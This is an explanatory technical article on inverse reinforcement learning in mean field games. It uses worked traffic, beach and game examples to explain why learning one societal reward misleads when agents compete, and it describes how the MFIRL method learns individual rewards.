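# Learning individual reward functions from demonstrations in large populations that both cooperate and compete

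## What does it mean to learn individual rewards from a large population?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. IRL starts with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and the actions it took in them. From these, it infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action so that the recorded behaviour rates as good, or close to the best available.

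Most work on IRL deals with one agent or a handful, but many systems of interest are far larger. In *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the examples of traffic networks with millions of vehicles, online games and the customers of online businesses. Members of such populations help each other in some ways and hinder each other in others, and what motivates any one member may not be what is good for the population on average. Methods for inferring rewards at this scale are new, and Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026) still describe the literature as sparse in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*.

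### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes as the opposite problem, infers the reward from samples of the policy.

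Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the demonstrations without inferring a reward. Suppose a commuter turns left at the bridge every morning. A cloned policy reproduces the left turn, which won't help on the day the bridge closes. Someone who has inferred that the commuter cares a lot about lost time and only a little about tolls can work out the detour. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained under, while a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. The idea goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's work of 2000. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites that work for the view that the reward is the most succinct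 and transferable description of a task.

The qualifier "in principle" matters because many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. Still, there is some experimental support. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the conditions under which an expert demonstrated. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods to learn an equally transferable reward, and the reward it learned generalised best to dynamics outside the training set.

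### Many agents

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. N agents act at the same time, their joint action (a¹, …, aᴺ) changes a shared state, and agent i receives its own reward rⁱ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies these games by their rewards. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. Competitive games include zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed games combine cooperation and competition.

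Drivers on a busy road have both shared and competing interests. They all get home sooner if nobody blocks the junction, but each driver also gains by taking a gap that another driver wanted. Cao and colleagues describe traffic congestion, like overfishing and deforestation, as a tragedy of the commons, in which people deplete a resource they all depend on.

When agents have different rewards, each agent's best policy is defined only relative to the policies of the others. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives this as the reason for replacing optimality with an equilibrium. The most common choice is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. IRL in a Markov game therefore means finding rewards under which the observed policies form an equilibrium.

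Doing this directly quickly becomes infeasible as the number of agents grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of 10 agents with 5 actions each, which have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. One of Chen and colleagues' test problems has 100 agents, each with 10 states and 2 actions, giving about 10³⁰ joint actions and 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds a type of equilibrium weaker than Nash, using a number of samples that depends on the size of the largest individual action set rather than the joint one. But the algorithm assumes the rewards are known, and the number of samples it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states, so it would be impractical for a problem with 10¹⁰⁰ joint states.

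### The mean field game

Mean field games do not list agents individually. Lasry and Lions, and independently Huang, Caines and Malhamé, introduced them in 2006 and 2007 using an idea from statistical physics. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) describes the two assumptions behind this idea, that the population is homogeneous and that each agent responds to the others only through their overall distribution. A pedestrian, for example, responds to how dense the crowd ahead is, regardless of who is in it.

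The construction starts with N agents who share one set of states and one set of actions. The mean field μ is the distribution given by the fraction of agents in each state as N grows without limit. For the 100-agent problem above, μ replaces a list of 100 states with ten numbers that add up to one.

Each agent's individual reward then takes the form r(s, a, μ), which is what the agent receives for its own state s and action a when the population looks like μ. The probability of moving to a new state s′ may also depend on the population and is written P(s′ | s, a, μ). On a road network, s could be a driver's position, a the next turn and μ the traffic on every street. Traffic affects both how pleasant the drive is and how far the driver gets in a minute.

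If everyone follows the policy π, the population moves forward by the McKean–Vlasov equation:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ μₜ(s) Σₐ πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ)

The share of agents in s′ at the next step is the sum, over all current states, of the share of agents in each state times the probability that an agent there chooses an action and lands in s′. Repeating this calculation from a given starting distribution produces the mean field flow, the sequence μ₀, μ₁, …, μ_T.

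A single agent is too small to alter the flow, so for a fixed flow it faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions change over time. A policy that maximizes reward in that process is a best response to the flow.

A mean field Nash equilibrium is a policy and a flow such that the policy is a best response to the flow, and the flow is what results when everyone follows the policy. Each depends on the other, so the equilibrium is a fixed point. The obvious way to compute one is to guess a flow, find a best response, compute the flow it produces, and repeat until the flow stops changing. Laurière and colleagues warn that this loop does not always converge, and a game can have several equilibria.

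In one of their examples, which can be solved by hand, people choose where to put a towel on a beach of length 1. They want to be near the ice cream stall and away from the crowd, so the reward for position a is −|a − stall| − ln ξ(a), where ξ(a) is the density of towels there. The game has a single move, so the distribution of chosen positions serves as the mean field. In equilibrium, all positions must give the same reward, or people would move to a better one, so ξ(a) must be proportional to e^(−|a − stall|). With the stall in the middle, the density is about 1.27 beside it and 0.77 at either end.

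Mean field games assume an infinite population. The usual justification for applying them to finite populations is that an equilibrium of the mean field game is an approximate equilibrium of the corresponding game with N agents. Under suitable conditions, the most that any agent could gain by deviating shrinks to zero as N grows. For a related family of equilibria, Laurière and colleagues give the rate as 1/√N. At that rate, increasing the population from 100 to 10,000 reduces the error only tenfold, so the approximation is worth checking for populations in the hundreds.

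### The individual's reward and society's

The societal reward is the average of the individual rewards over the whole population:

r̄(μ, π) = Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a, μ)

A social optimum is the policy, together with the flow it produces, that maximizes total societal reward. In an equilibrium, each agent chooses a best response while taking the population as given. A planner seeking the social optimum instead changes everyone's policy at once, which also changes the population.

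On the beach, maximising the average reward gives the same density of towels as the equilibrium. The two outcomes differ in the mean field version of the prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues describe, where each member of the population cooperates or defects. If a share p cooperates, a cooperator receives a reward of 4p − 1 and a defector receives 4p. Defecting gives one unit more whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone defects and receives 0. The societal reward is 3p, which is highest when everyone cooperates and receives 3.

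The example also contradicts a remark by Chen and colleagues, who treat a social optimum as the equilibrium with the highest return and infer that a unique equilibrium must be socially optimal. The prisoner's dilemma has a unique equilibrium, and it is the worst outcome for society. Their main argument does not depend on the remark, since it rests on the difference between a social optimum and an equilibrium.

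Population-level IRL infers the societal reward by treating the population as one decision-maker, whose state is the mean field and whose action is a policy for everybody. Individual-level IRL infers the individual reward by looking for an r(s, a, μ) under which the demonstrated policy is a best response to the demonstrated flow. Chen and colleagues show that the population-level approach is sound only if the agents are fully cooperative. Averaging the individual reward gives the societal reward, but different individual rewards can have the same average. For example, a game that gave every player a reward of 3p, whether they cooperated or defected, would have the same societal reward as the prisoner's dilemma but no incentive to defect.

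### Agents who make mistakes

Nash equilibrium assumes that nobody ever picks an inferior action. Real demonstrators do, and a single such action in the data would rule out rewards that are otherwise right. The quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, relaxes the assumption. Each agent sees the value of every action with some random error and takes the one that looks best. Better actions are then more frequent without being certain. With the most common form of error the probabilities are

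π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking a in s, given what everyone else does, and α is the temperature. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games*, carry the concept over to mean field games. As α falls towards zero, the agents' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. As it grows without limit, they choose uniformly at random. *EvoQRE* (2026) applies the same formula to simulated traffic, with a rationality parameter λ in place of 1/α.

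In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting always yields one unit more than cooperating, so the formula gives a share of cooperators of 1/(1 + e^(1/α)). This share is 27 per cent at a temperature α of 1 and under 1 per cent at 0.2. An observer who saw 27 per cent cooperating and assumed perfect rationality would have to infer a reward for cooperation that nobody has.

Papers define Q differently when a game has more than one step. Eich and colleagues distinguish three versions, in which agents expect to keep making mistakes, expect to act perfectly from the next step on, or value randomness for its own sake. All three lead to the formula's exponential shape and agree at the extremes of temperature, but in between they can produce different policies from the same reward, so an IRL method has to choose one.

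### Two meanings of "individual"

In most work on mean field games, all agents share the same reward function r(s, a, μ), which is called "individual" because it gives the reward one agent receives rather than the average. Two people on the beach at different distances from the stall get different rewards from the same function. Chen and colleagues use "individual" in this sense. Their demonstrations are the paths of single agents, and since the agents are interchangeable, every path is evidence about the same function.

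In other work, "individual" means that the agents want different things. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a separate reward function for each player in a Markov game. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the joint reward as a list of functions, one per agent, each depending on the state and all agents' actions. A courier with a deadline and a learner driver on the same street, in the same traffic, can value the same overtaking manoeuvre differently, in which case no shared function of position, action and traffic can describe both.

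Whether people share a reward function determines how much data is available to learn each one. If a thousand drivers share a reward function, there are a thousand recordings to learn it from, but if each driver has their own, there is only one recording for each function. A compromise is to divide the population into a small number of groups, such as couriers, commuters and learners, each with its own reward function and mean field. Laurière and colleagues call this a multi-population mean field game. It keeps the mathematics manageable, provided that someone knows or can infer who belongs to which group.

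### Prediction when the crowd changes

The case for learning rewards is stronger in a population than for a lone commuter. In the standard mean field game, a policy depends on the agent's own state and the time, but not on the crowd. Laurière and colleagues point out that agents with such policies respond well to the equilibrium crowd but cannot adjust if the crowd turns out differently. A copied policy is therefore fitted to the crowd in the demonstrations. When a road closes, the closure affects each driver directly and also changes where other drivers go.

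Once we have a reward, we can solve for the equilibrium under new conditions. If the ice cream stall moves to one end of the beach, the reward implies a density of about 1.58 beside it and 0.58 at the far end. A copy of last year's behaviour would still predict a crowd around the middle. Chen and colleagues test learned rewards in a similar way, by changing the transition function and comparing the behaviour implied by the learned reward with that implied by the true one.

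Such a prediction can fail even if the learned reward fitted the old data perfectly. If the learner had described the beach by position instead of by distance from the stall, it would have inferred a preference for the middle of the beach and kept predicting a crowd there after the stall had moved. When agents have different rewards, the prediction also depends on how many agents of each type there are, because doubling the number of couriers on a road changes the equilibrium even if each courier's reward stays the same.

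## Why does one reward for the whole population mislead when agents compete?

The first method for learning rewards in mean field games worked at the population level. In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) wanted to predict how the users of a social network move between topics over a day. Time-series models can extrapolate such movements but don't explain why users make them, so Yang and colleagues modelled the users as players of a mean field game and inferred the reward.

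### The population as one decision-maker

In their model, an agent's state is the topic it is posting about. Its action is a list of probabilities for switching to each topic in the next hour. Its reward depends on those probabilities and on the share of users posting about each topic.

Yang and colleagues then replace all the agents with one imaginary decision-maker, who sees the mean field μ, sets a policy π for everybody and receives the societal reward r̄(μ, π). The McKean–Vlasov equation determines the next state without randomness. With 15 topics, the state is 15 numbers and the action is a 15 × 15 table, regardless of the number of users.

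They offer a proof that solving the game and solving this decision problem come to the same thing. If so, any single-agent IRL method will do. They chose maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a recorded day τ grows exponentially with its total reward R(τ):

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible days, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list all possible days, so the algorithm estimates Z from simulated ones. It adjusts a neural network for the reward so that recorded days score well compared with simulated days. It then trains a new policy on that reward, simulates more days, and repeats. The network takes in the mean field and the policy and returns a single number for the population, with no breakdown by agent.

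### The test on Twitter

Yang and colleagues followed 406 Twitter users in Atlanta for 27 days. Each morning at 9 they recorded the 14 trending topics and added a "null topic" for users who posted on none of them. Every hour until midnight they counted the users on each topic and the switches between topics. They trained on 21 days and predicted the other six days from each day's starting distribution of users across topics.

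The main baseline was a vector autoregression, which predicts each topic's share as a weighted sum of all the shares in earlier hours. Error was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The mean field model's error was 58 per cent lower than the autoregression's for the last hour of the day and 40 per cent lower on average over the day. A recurrent neural network's error was roughly a hundred times larger than either model's.

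The baselines were weak, though. The autoregression used the previous 18 hours of data on 15 topics, so it had to fit 270 weights for each topic from only 336 hourly readings. The neural network's error was so large that the network had probably learned very little.

The learned reward was highest when most users were on popular topics and moving towards even more popular ones. Nobody knows a Twitter user's true reward, so Yang and colleagues could not check the learned reward against it, and they say its link to anything the users were optimising needs more study. Their policy also had only one adjustable parameter, the strength of users' drift towards popular topics, so the design made this result more likely. The forecasts are better evidence, although a wrong reward can also produce accurate forecasts.

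### Two roads

Chen and colleagues object to treating the population as a single decision-maker. Such a decision-maker would choose the social optimum, but self-interested agents usually reach a Nash equilibrium that differs from it. Population-level IRL then searches for a reward that would make that equilibrium the social optimum.

For example, suppose many drivers choose between two roads. If a share x of them takes the first road, each driver there gets a reward of −θx, where θ measures how much they mind congestion. The second road never jams and always gives a reward of −0.6. All drivers have the same reward function, and the true θ is 1.

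In a Nash equilibrium, both roads must give the same reward, or drivers would switch. So −x = −0.6, which means that 60 per cent take the first road and everyone gets −0.6. The average reward is

r̄(x) = −θx² − 0.6(1 − x)

With θ = 1, this is highest at x = 0.3, where it equals −0.51. Too many drivers take the first road because each ignores the delay they cause others.

Now suppose that two learners observe x = 0.6 and know the reward of the second road. The individual-level learner looks for the θ that makes drivers indifferent between the roads. It solves −0.6θ = −0.6 and gets θ = 1. The population-level learner looks for the θ that makes x = 0.6 the best split for society. The average reward peaks at x = 0.3/θ, so it gets θ = 0.5. (Drivers who gave some weight to each other's delays, like the partly altruistic agents that Cao and colleagues study, would imply a value in between.)

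| | True game | Individual-level learner | Population-level learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share on the first road if the second road's reward falls to −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average reward at x = 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.42 |
| Average reward at x = 0.3 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.465 |

The population-level learner has the wrong θ but still predicts how traffic will respond when the second road changes. Its error appears when evaluating whether a change would improve traffic. Suppose the city charges a toll of 0.3 on the first road and returns the money equally to all drivers. The share on the first road falls to 0.3, as both learners predict, and the average reward rises from −0.6 to −0.51. Under the population-level learner's θ, the same toll lowers the average reward from −0.42 to −0.465, because that learner assumes the original traffic was optimal.

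Using θ = 0.5 as a single driver's reward would also be a mistake. The first road would then give −0.5 even with every driver on it, which is more than the second road's −0.6, so the model would predict that nobody takes the second road.

The traffic game, like the prisoner's dilemma, contradicts Chen and colleagues' remark that a unique equilibrium must be socially optimal. Its social optimum isn't an equilibrium, since at x = 0.3 drivers on the second road get −0.6 and could get −0.3 by switching. Correcting the remark strengthens their case against the reduction, because it shows that the reduction can fail even when the equilibrium is unique.

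### Where the proof goes wrong

The two-road example also shows the gap in Yang and colleagues' proof. Suppose that drivers pick a road in one period and receive its reward in the next. The proof starts from the equilibrium conditions, in which each agent treats future rewards as fixed. Both roads give −0.6 in equilibrium, so with rewards fixed at that level, every split averages −0.6 and the equilibrium split, x = 0.6, is as good as any other. The last line of the proof replaces these fixed rewards with ones that change with the split. The average to maximise is then −x² − 0.6(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.3.

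Later work on IRL for mean field games accepts that the reduction is limited to cooperative agents. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes the reduction as covering the case where all agents share the same societal reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) says that the reduction assumes a "common reward structure". That phrase is easy to misread, because agents with a common reward function can still compete, as the drivers above do for the road.

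Population-level IRL is sound only if the population has reached the social optimum, for example because a planner chose everyone's policy. Even a shared reward doesn't guarantee this. If every driver received the average reward of all drivers, no single driver could noticeably change it, so nobody would have a reason to switch roads and every split of drivers across the roads would be an equilibrium.

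### Potential games

The population-level learner's forecasts were right because its average reward with θ = 0.5, which is −0.5x² − 0.6(1 − x), is the potential function of the traffic game. A potential is a single function of the population that captures every agent's incentive to switch.

Graber (2024), in *Remarks on potential mean field games*, gives a simple version for a continuum of players, due to the economist William Sandholm. Suppose there are n actions, shares x₁, …, xₙ of the population choose them, and action i gives the reward fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ). The game has a potential F if

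∂F/∂xᵢ = fᵢ for every action i

For the two roads, F = −½x₁² − 0.6x₂, and its derivatives are −x₁ and −0.6, the true rewards.

Any population that maximises F is an equilibrium. If a small share h of agents moves from action j to action i, F changes by about h(fᵢ − fⱼ). At a maximum this change can't be positive, so no agent using j would gain by switching to i.

The potential and the societal reward count congestion differently. If the drivers entered the first road one after another, the potential would count only the drivers already there when each one arrives, giving a total congestion penalty of ½x². The societal reward counts the full crowd for every driver, so its total is x². A learner that mistakes the potential for the societal reward therefore halves the congestion penalty.

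Potential games grew out of congestion games, in which a player's reward depends on how many others use the same resources. Graber notes that every finite congestion game has a potential, and that Monderer and Shapley proved every finite potential game equivalent to a congestion game. Traffic models often use this. In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used speeds from more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts, recorded every minute of 2012. They assume that the travel time on a road depends only on the traffic on that road. The sum of the integrals of these travel times is then a potential, which traffic in equilibrium minimises.

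Zhang and colleagues separate the drivers' objectives from society's. They infer traffic flows from the speeds and look for travel-time functions under which the flows are close to an equilibrium for self-interested drivers. They then use the same functions to compute the routing that would minimise total travel time. The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time in equilibrium to this minimum. For the two roads above, it is 0.6/0.51, or about 1.18. A population-level learner assumes that the traffic it observes is optimal, so it would give a price of anarchy of 1 for any traffic it could fit.

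A reward learned for the whole population can sometimes still yield the individual rewards. Höfer (2024), in *Optimal Control and Potential Games in the Mean Field*, proves that a solution to a planner's problem is also a Nash equilibrium of an associated game, and that this game always has a potential. Someone who knows that the drivers are self-interested can therefore treat the learned societal reward as a potential and differentiate it. On the two roads, this recovers the individual rewards, −x and −0.6. *A mean field game inverse problem* (2020) similarly writes the game as one optimisation problem, and recovers the unknown costs from the population's observed density and velocity.

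The repair works only if the learner's model can represent the potential. Suppose the first road gives −θ(1 + x), the second gives −1.5, and the true θ is again 1. Half the drivers take each road, and a population-level learner infers θ = 0.75. If the second road's reward falls to −1.8, the share of drivers on the first road rises to 0.8, but the learner predicts 0.7. The learner could have found the potential and predicted correctly if it had separate parameters for the fixed and congestion terms in the first road's reward, and observations from several days with different conditions.

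### When a societal reward is enough

Population-level IRL is appropriate when one operator controls a whole fleet, or when agents actually optimise a joint objective. Cao, Li and Wang (2026), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise*, study a population that minimises the sum of its members' costs. Each agent's cost depends on its effort and on how its state compares with the population's average. Their algorithm recovers cost weights that reproduce the population's behaviour, though other weights would reproduce it equally well. They call their method the first IRL for mean field social optimisation, but if Chen and colleagues are right, Yang and colleagues had already developed such a method unintentionally.

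Self-interested agents can also reach a social optimum. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, work out when they do so in a class of continuous-time games. Roughly, an efficient equilibrium exists from every starting point exactly when adding an agent has the same total effect on all the others, wherever that agent goes.

The beach game from the previous section meets this condition. At a spot with towel density ξ, one more towel lowers each neighbour's reward by 1/ξ. There are ξ neighbours, so the total reduction is 1 everywhere. The two-road game doesn't meet it, because one more driver lowers the others' total reward by x on the first road and by nothing on the second. Cardaliaguet and Rainer conclude that games seldom meet the condition in practice and that equilibria are generally inefficient.

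Symmetry can also make a single equilibrium coincide with the social optimum. In Left-Right, one of Chen and colleagues' test games, agents choose a side and lose reward equal to the share of agents on it. Each agent therefore lowers the reward of others on its side, but the equilibrium and the social optimum both split the agents evenly. Demonstrations from selfish and cooperative agents would look the same, so this game can't be used to detect the bias in population-level IRL.

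One reward for the whole population is enough for forecasting alone if the game has a potential, the learner can represent that potential, and the population maximises it. The last condition can fail when the game has several equilibria. Graber points out that every population that optimises the potential is an equilibrium, but some equilibria do not optimise it.

Suppose two messaging apps each become more valuable as more people use them. If a share x of people uses app A and the rest use app B, each A user gets a value of 2x and each B user gets 1 − x. Everyone using B is an equilibrium, since nobody wants to be alone on A, but everyone would be better off if they all used A. A population-level learner that sees everyone on B, and knows only that each app's value is proportional to its share of users, would wrongly conclude that B is at least as good as A. An individual-level learner would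 conclude only that a person gains nothing by switching to an empty app, which is true but much less informative.

### When no societal reward will do

Some games have no potential at all. One is the version of rock-paper-scissors that Chen and colleagues use as a test. Writing R, P and S for the shares of agents playing each move, the rewards are:

- Rock gives 2S − P.
- Paper gives 4R − 2S.
- Scissors gives 6P − 3R.

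If everyone starts on rock and agents switch to paper a few at a time, each agent gains at the moment of switching, and these gains add up to 2.5. Moving everyone from paper to scissors in the same way adds 4, and moving them from scissors back to rock adds another 2.5. A potential would have to rise by 9 over this cycle, even though the population ends where it began.

No societal reward can predict the equilibrium of such a game under all tolls. Suppose there were a smooth function F such that, for any fixed tolls on the three moves, maximising F minus the tolls gave the equilibrium. For any population that uses all three moves, some tolls make the moves equally attractive, so that population is an equilibrium and must maximise F minus those tolls. This requires the slopes of F to match the differences between the individual rewards. Since the same holds for every such population, F would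 be a potential, which this game does not have. A learner can always find a function that peaks at the one population it has observed, but that function will predict the wrong equilibrium for some tolls.

The argument against a single reward concerns exact equilibria. *Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (Li, Zhang and Zhao, 2017) studies games in which agents respond to the population's average state. These are not potential games, but under a mild condition their approximate equilibria coincide with the solution of a social welfare problem.

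A general test for a potential is whether one more agent choosing action i affects the reward for j just as one more agent choosing j affects the reward for i, apart from effects that shift all rewards equally. Traffic with different kinds of vehicles can easily fail this symmetry test, for example if a truck delays each car more than a car delays each truck.

Graber also shows that when agents respond to others' positions but not their movements, the game can have a potential only if the cost of an agent's own movement does not depend on the crowd. Pedestrians who find it more tiring to walk fast in a dense crowd would violate this condition.

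Inverse methods for traffic can do without a potential by using the equilibrium condition directly. In *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization* (2013), the cost of a road may depend on traffic elsewhere in the network. If x* is the observed traffic and c(x*) lists the current cost of each road, then x* is an equilibrium when

c(x*) · (x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible traffic pattern x

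No other routing would have a lower total cost if costs were held fixed at c(x*), just as a single driver takes the traffic as given. *Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization* (2017) applies the same approach to networks where cars and trucks have different cost functions. Individual-level IRL extends this condition to agents who make a sequence of decisions, by holding the demonstrated mean field flow fixed and comparing policies against it.

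## How can one agent's reward be learned among hundreds of others?

Mean Field IRL (MFIRL), a method from Chen and colleagues, learns an individual agent's reward by treating the other agents as a crowd that does not react to it. For example, a single driver can't noticeably change the traffic, so the recorded traffic can stand in for all the other drivers. MFIRL then looks for a reward under which no driver could have done better in that traffic by driving differently.

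MFIRL assumes that all agents share one reward function r(s, a, μ) and learns it from their pooled recordings. If couriers and learner drivers had different rewards, pooling would produce one function that might describe neither group.

### Fixing the crowd

The data are M recordings, each listing the states and actions of one agent over the whole game. MFIRL first estimates the mean field flow by counting:

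μ̂ₜ(s) = (number of recordings in state s at time t) / M

If 60 of 100 recorded drivers are on the first road at a given time, the estimated share on that road is 0.6. For a share near one half, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent recordings and 1.6 points with 1,000. MFIRL makes this estimate once and keeps it fixed while comparing different rewards.

With the crowd fixed, the learner has to solve only one agent's decision problem for each candidate reward. Otherwise, it would have to compute a whole equilibrium for each one, and the usual loop of best responses and flows may never converge. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) shows that when states and actions are finite, the loop lacks the property that normally guarantees convergence, unless it gives the same flow for every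 starting crowd.

### The objective

Let J(μ, π) be the total discounted reward that one agent can expect if it follows the policy π while the crowd follows the flow μ. Let πᴱ and μᴱ be the demonstrators' policy and flow. Individual-level IRL looks for the reward that maximises

J(μᴱ, πᴱ) − max_π J(μᴱ, π)

The first term is what the demonstrators earn under the candidate reward. The second is the most a single agent could earn in the same population. The difference can't be positive, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrators play a best response.

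Population-level IRL uses almost the same formula. The only change is that in the second term the whole crowd adopts the policy π, so the flow changes with it. The two-road game from the previous section shows how much this matters. There, θ is how much drivers mind congestion on the first road, its true value is 1, and 60 per cent of drivers take that road. The scores for three candidate values of θ are:

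| Candidate θ | Individual-level score | Population-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The population-level score penalises the true θ by 0.09, the gap between the equilibrium average of −0.6 and the best possible average of −0.51. The individual-level score does not penalise it, since no driver could gain by switching roads alone.

Cui and Koeppl define the exploitability of a policy as the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else follows it. The individual-level score is the negative of the demonstrators' exploitability, so MFIRL chooses the reward under which the demonstrators are least exploitable.

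In practice, the reward is a neural network r_ω with adjustable parameters ω, and the recordings supply the first term:

L(ω) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ r_ω(sₜʲ, aₜʲ, μ̂ₜ) − J(μ̂, π^ω)

Here sₜʲ and aₜʲ are the state and action in recording j at time t, and π^ω is a best response to the estimated flow under r_ω.

### Finding the best response

The best response comes from backward induction. At the last step, the value of an action is just its immediate reward. At earlier steps, it also includes the value of the best action available afterwards:

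Q(t, s, a) = r_ω(s, a, μ̂ₜ) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, μ̂ₜ) maxₐ′ Q(t+1, s′, a′)

In each state, the best response picks an action with the highest Q. For a game with 10 states, 2 actions and 50 steps, one pass takes about 10,000 multiplications, regardless of the number of agents.

Chen and colleagues then need to know how L changes when ω changes slightly. The best response makes this awkward because it jumps. In the two-road game, it is the first road for any θ below 1 and the second road for any θ above 1. They replace it with a Boltzmann policy π̃, which chooses actions by the quantal response formula, with β as the inverse of the temperature. Q̃ is the value of an action when the agent follows this noisier policy afterwards. The gradient used to update the reward is then

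∇L ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_ω(sₜʲ, aₜʲ, μ̂ₜ) − ∇J(μ̂, π̃)

The first part raises the reward of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the reward of what the computed agent would do. The second part is harder to calculate because changing the reward also changes the agent's choices:

∇π̃ₜ(a | s) = β π̃ₜ(a | s) [∇Q̃(t, s, a) − Σₐ′ π̃ₜ(a′ | s) ∇Q̃(t, s, a′)]

An action becomes more likely if the change in ω raises its value by more than the average for that state. The gradient of Q̃ at one step depends on the gradients of both π̃ and Q̃ at the next step, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the game.

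This recursion requires a lot of computation in long games. Chen and colleagues suggest following it for only H steps and using the gradients from the previous update after that. They argue that ω changes little between updates and that discounting shrinks the error. The second argument is weaker here because their discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 50 steps away still keeps 60 per cent of its value.

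The algorithm is also described as working when the transition function P is unknown. Here, "unknown" means that nobody has to write P down, because the learner can draw next states from a simulator. For real traffic, someone would still have to build that simulator, and errors in it would distort the learned reward.

The Boltzmann policy isn't strictly necessary, because the score changes continuously even where the best response jumps. In the two-road game, the score rises steadily until θ reaches the correct value of 1, then falls steadily. A learner could climb it by treating the current best response as fixed at each update. But the score has a sharp corner at the correct value, so the updates would overshoot unless the steps kept shrinking.

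### A hundred samples from one play

Chen and colleagues call one run of the game with all N agents a game play. A game play with 100 agents gives MFIRL 100 recordings. Population-level IRL averages those recordings into one flow and one policy, so it gets only one sample from each game play.

MFIRL and population-level IRL learn from the same recordings, but population-level IRL discards much of the information in them. Suppose one firm invests when its product is poor and another stops investing when its product is good. MFIRL can use these as two separate choices by agents with the same reward. Population-level IRL uses only a table of how often firms invest at each level of quality, and has to fit the whole table with one number for the industry.

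The advantage is smaller than a factor of 100 for two reasons. First, recordings from the same play aren't always independent. In an epidemic, for example, a chance rise in infections increases the risk for everyone who goes out. Second, all 100 agents face the same crowd, so extra recordings are more useful for learning how the reward depends on an agent's own state and action than how it depends on the crowd.

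### What the consistency theorem proves

According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, the true reward parameters are one of the solutions of L(ω) = 0, given unlimited independent recordings of an equilibrium. They say the theorem shows that MFIRL is a consistent estimator of these parameters, but consistency is a stronger claim, because it means that the estimates approach the true parameters as the data grow.

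With enough recordings, the estimated flow equals the true flow. L is then zero exactly when the demonstrated policy and flow form an equilibrium under r_ω. They form one under the true reward, so the true parameters solve the equation, though the proof does not rule out other solutions.

More than one reward always gets a score of zero, if the network can represent them. A constant reward gives every policy the same return, so the demonstrators' policy is a best response and the score is zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes this point about single-agent IRL, where a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible answer. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number, so a reward that scores zero still does after rescaling. A reward that fits badly can also score close to zero if all its values are tiny.

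The field has had this problem since Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which begins by characterising all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards may be feasible but say they don't intend to find them all, since any feasible reward explains the demonstrations. However, some feasible rewards, such as a constant one, can't be used to predict what drivers will do when a road closes.

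*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* classes MFIRL as a maximum-margin method, but MFIRL's objective doesn't require the demonstrators to beat other policies by any margin. A constant reward already achieves the highest possible score, which is zero. If the demonstrators sometimes choose inferior actions, the true reward scores below zero, and so below the constant reward.

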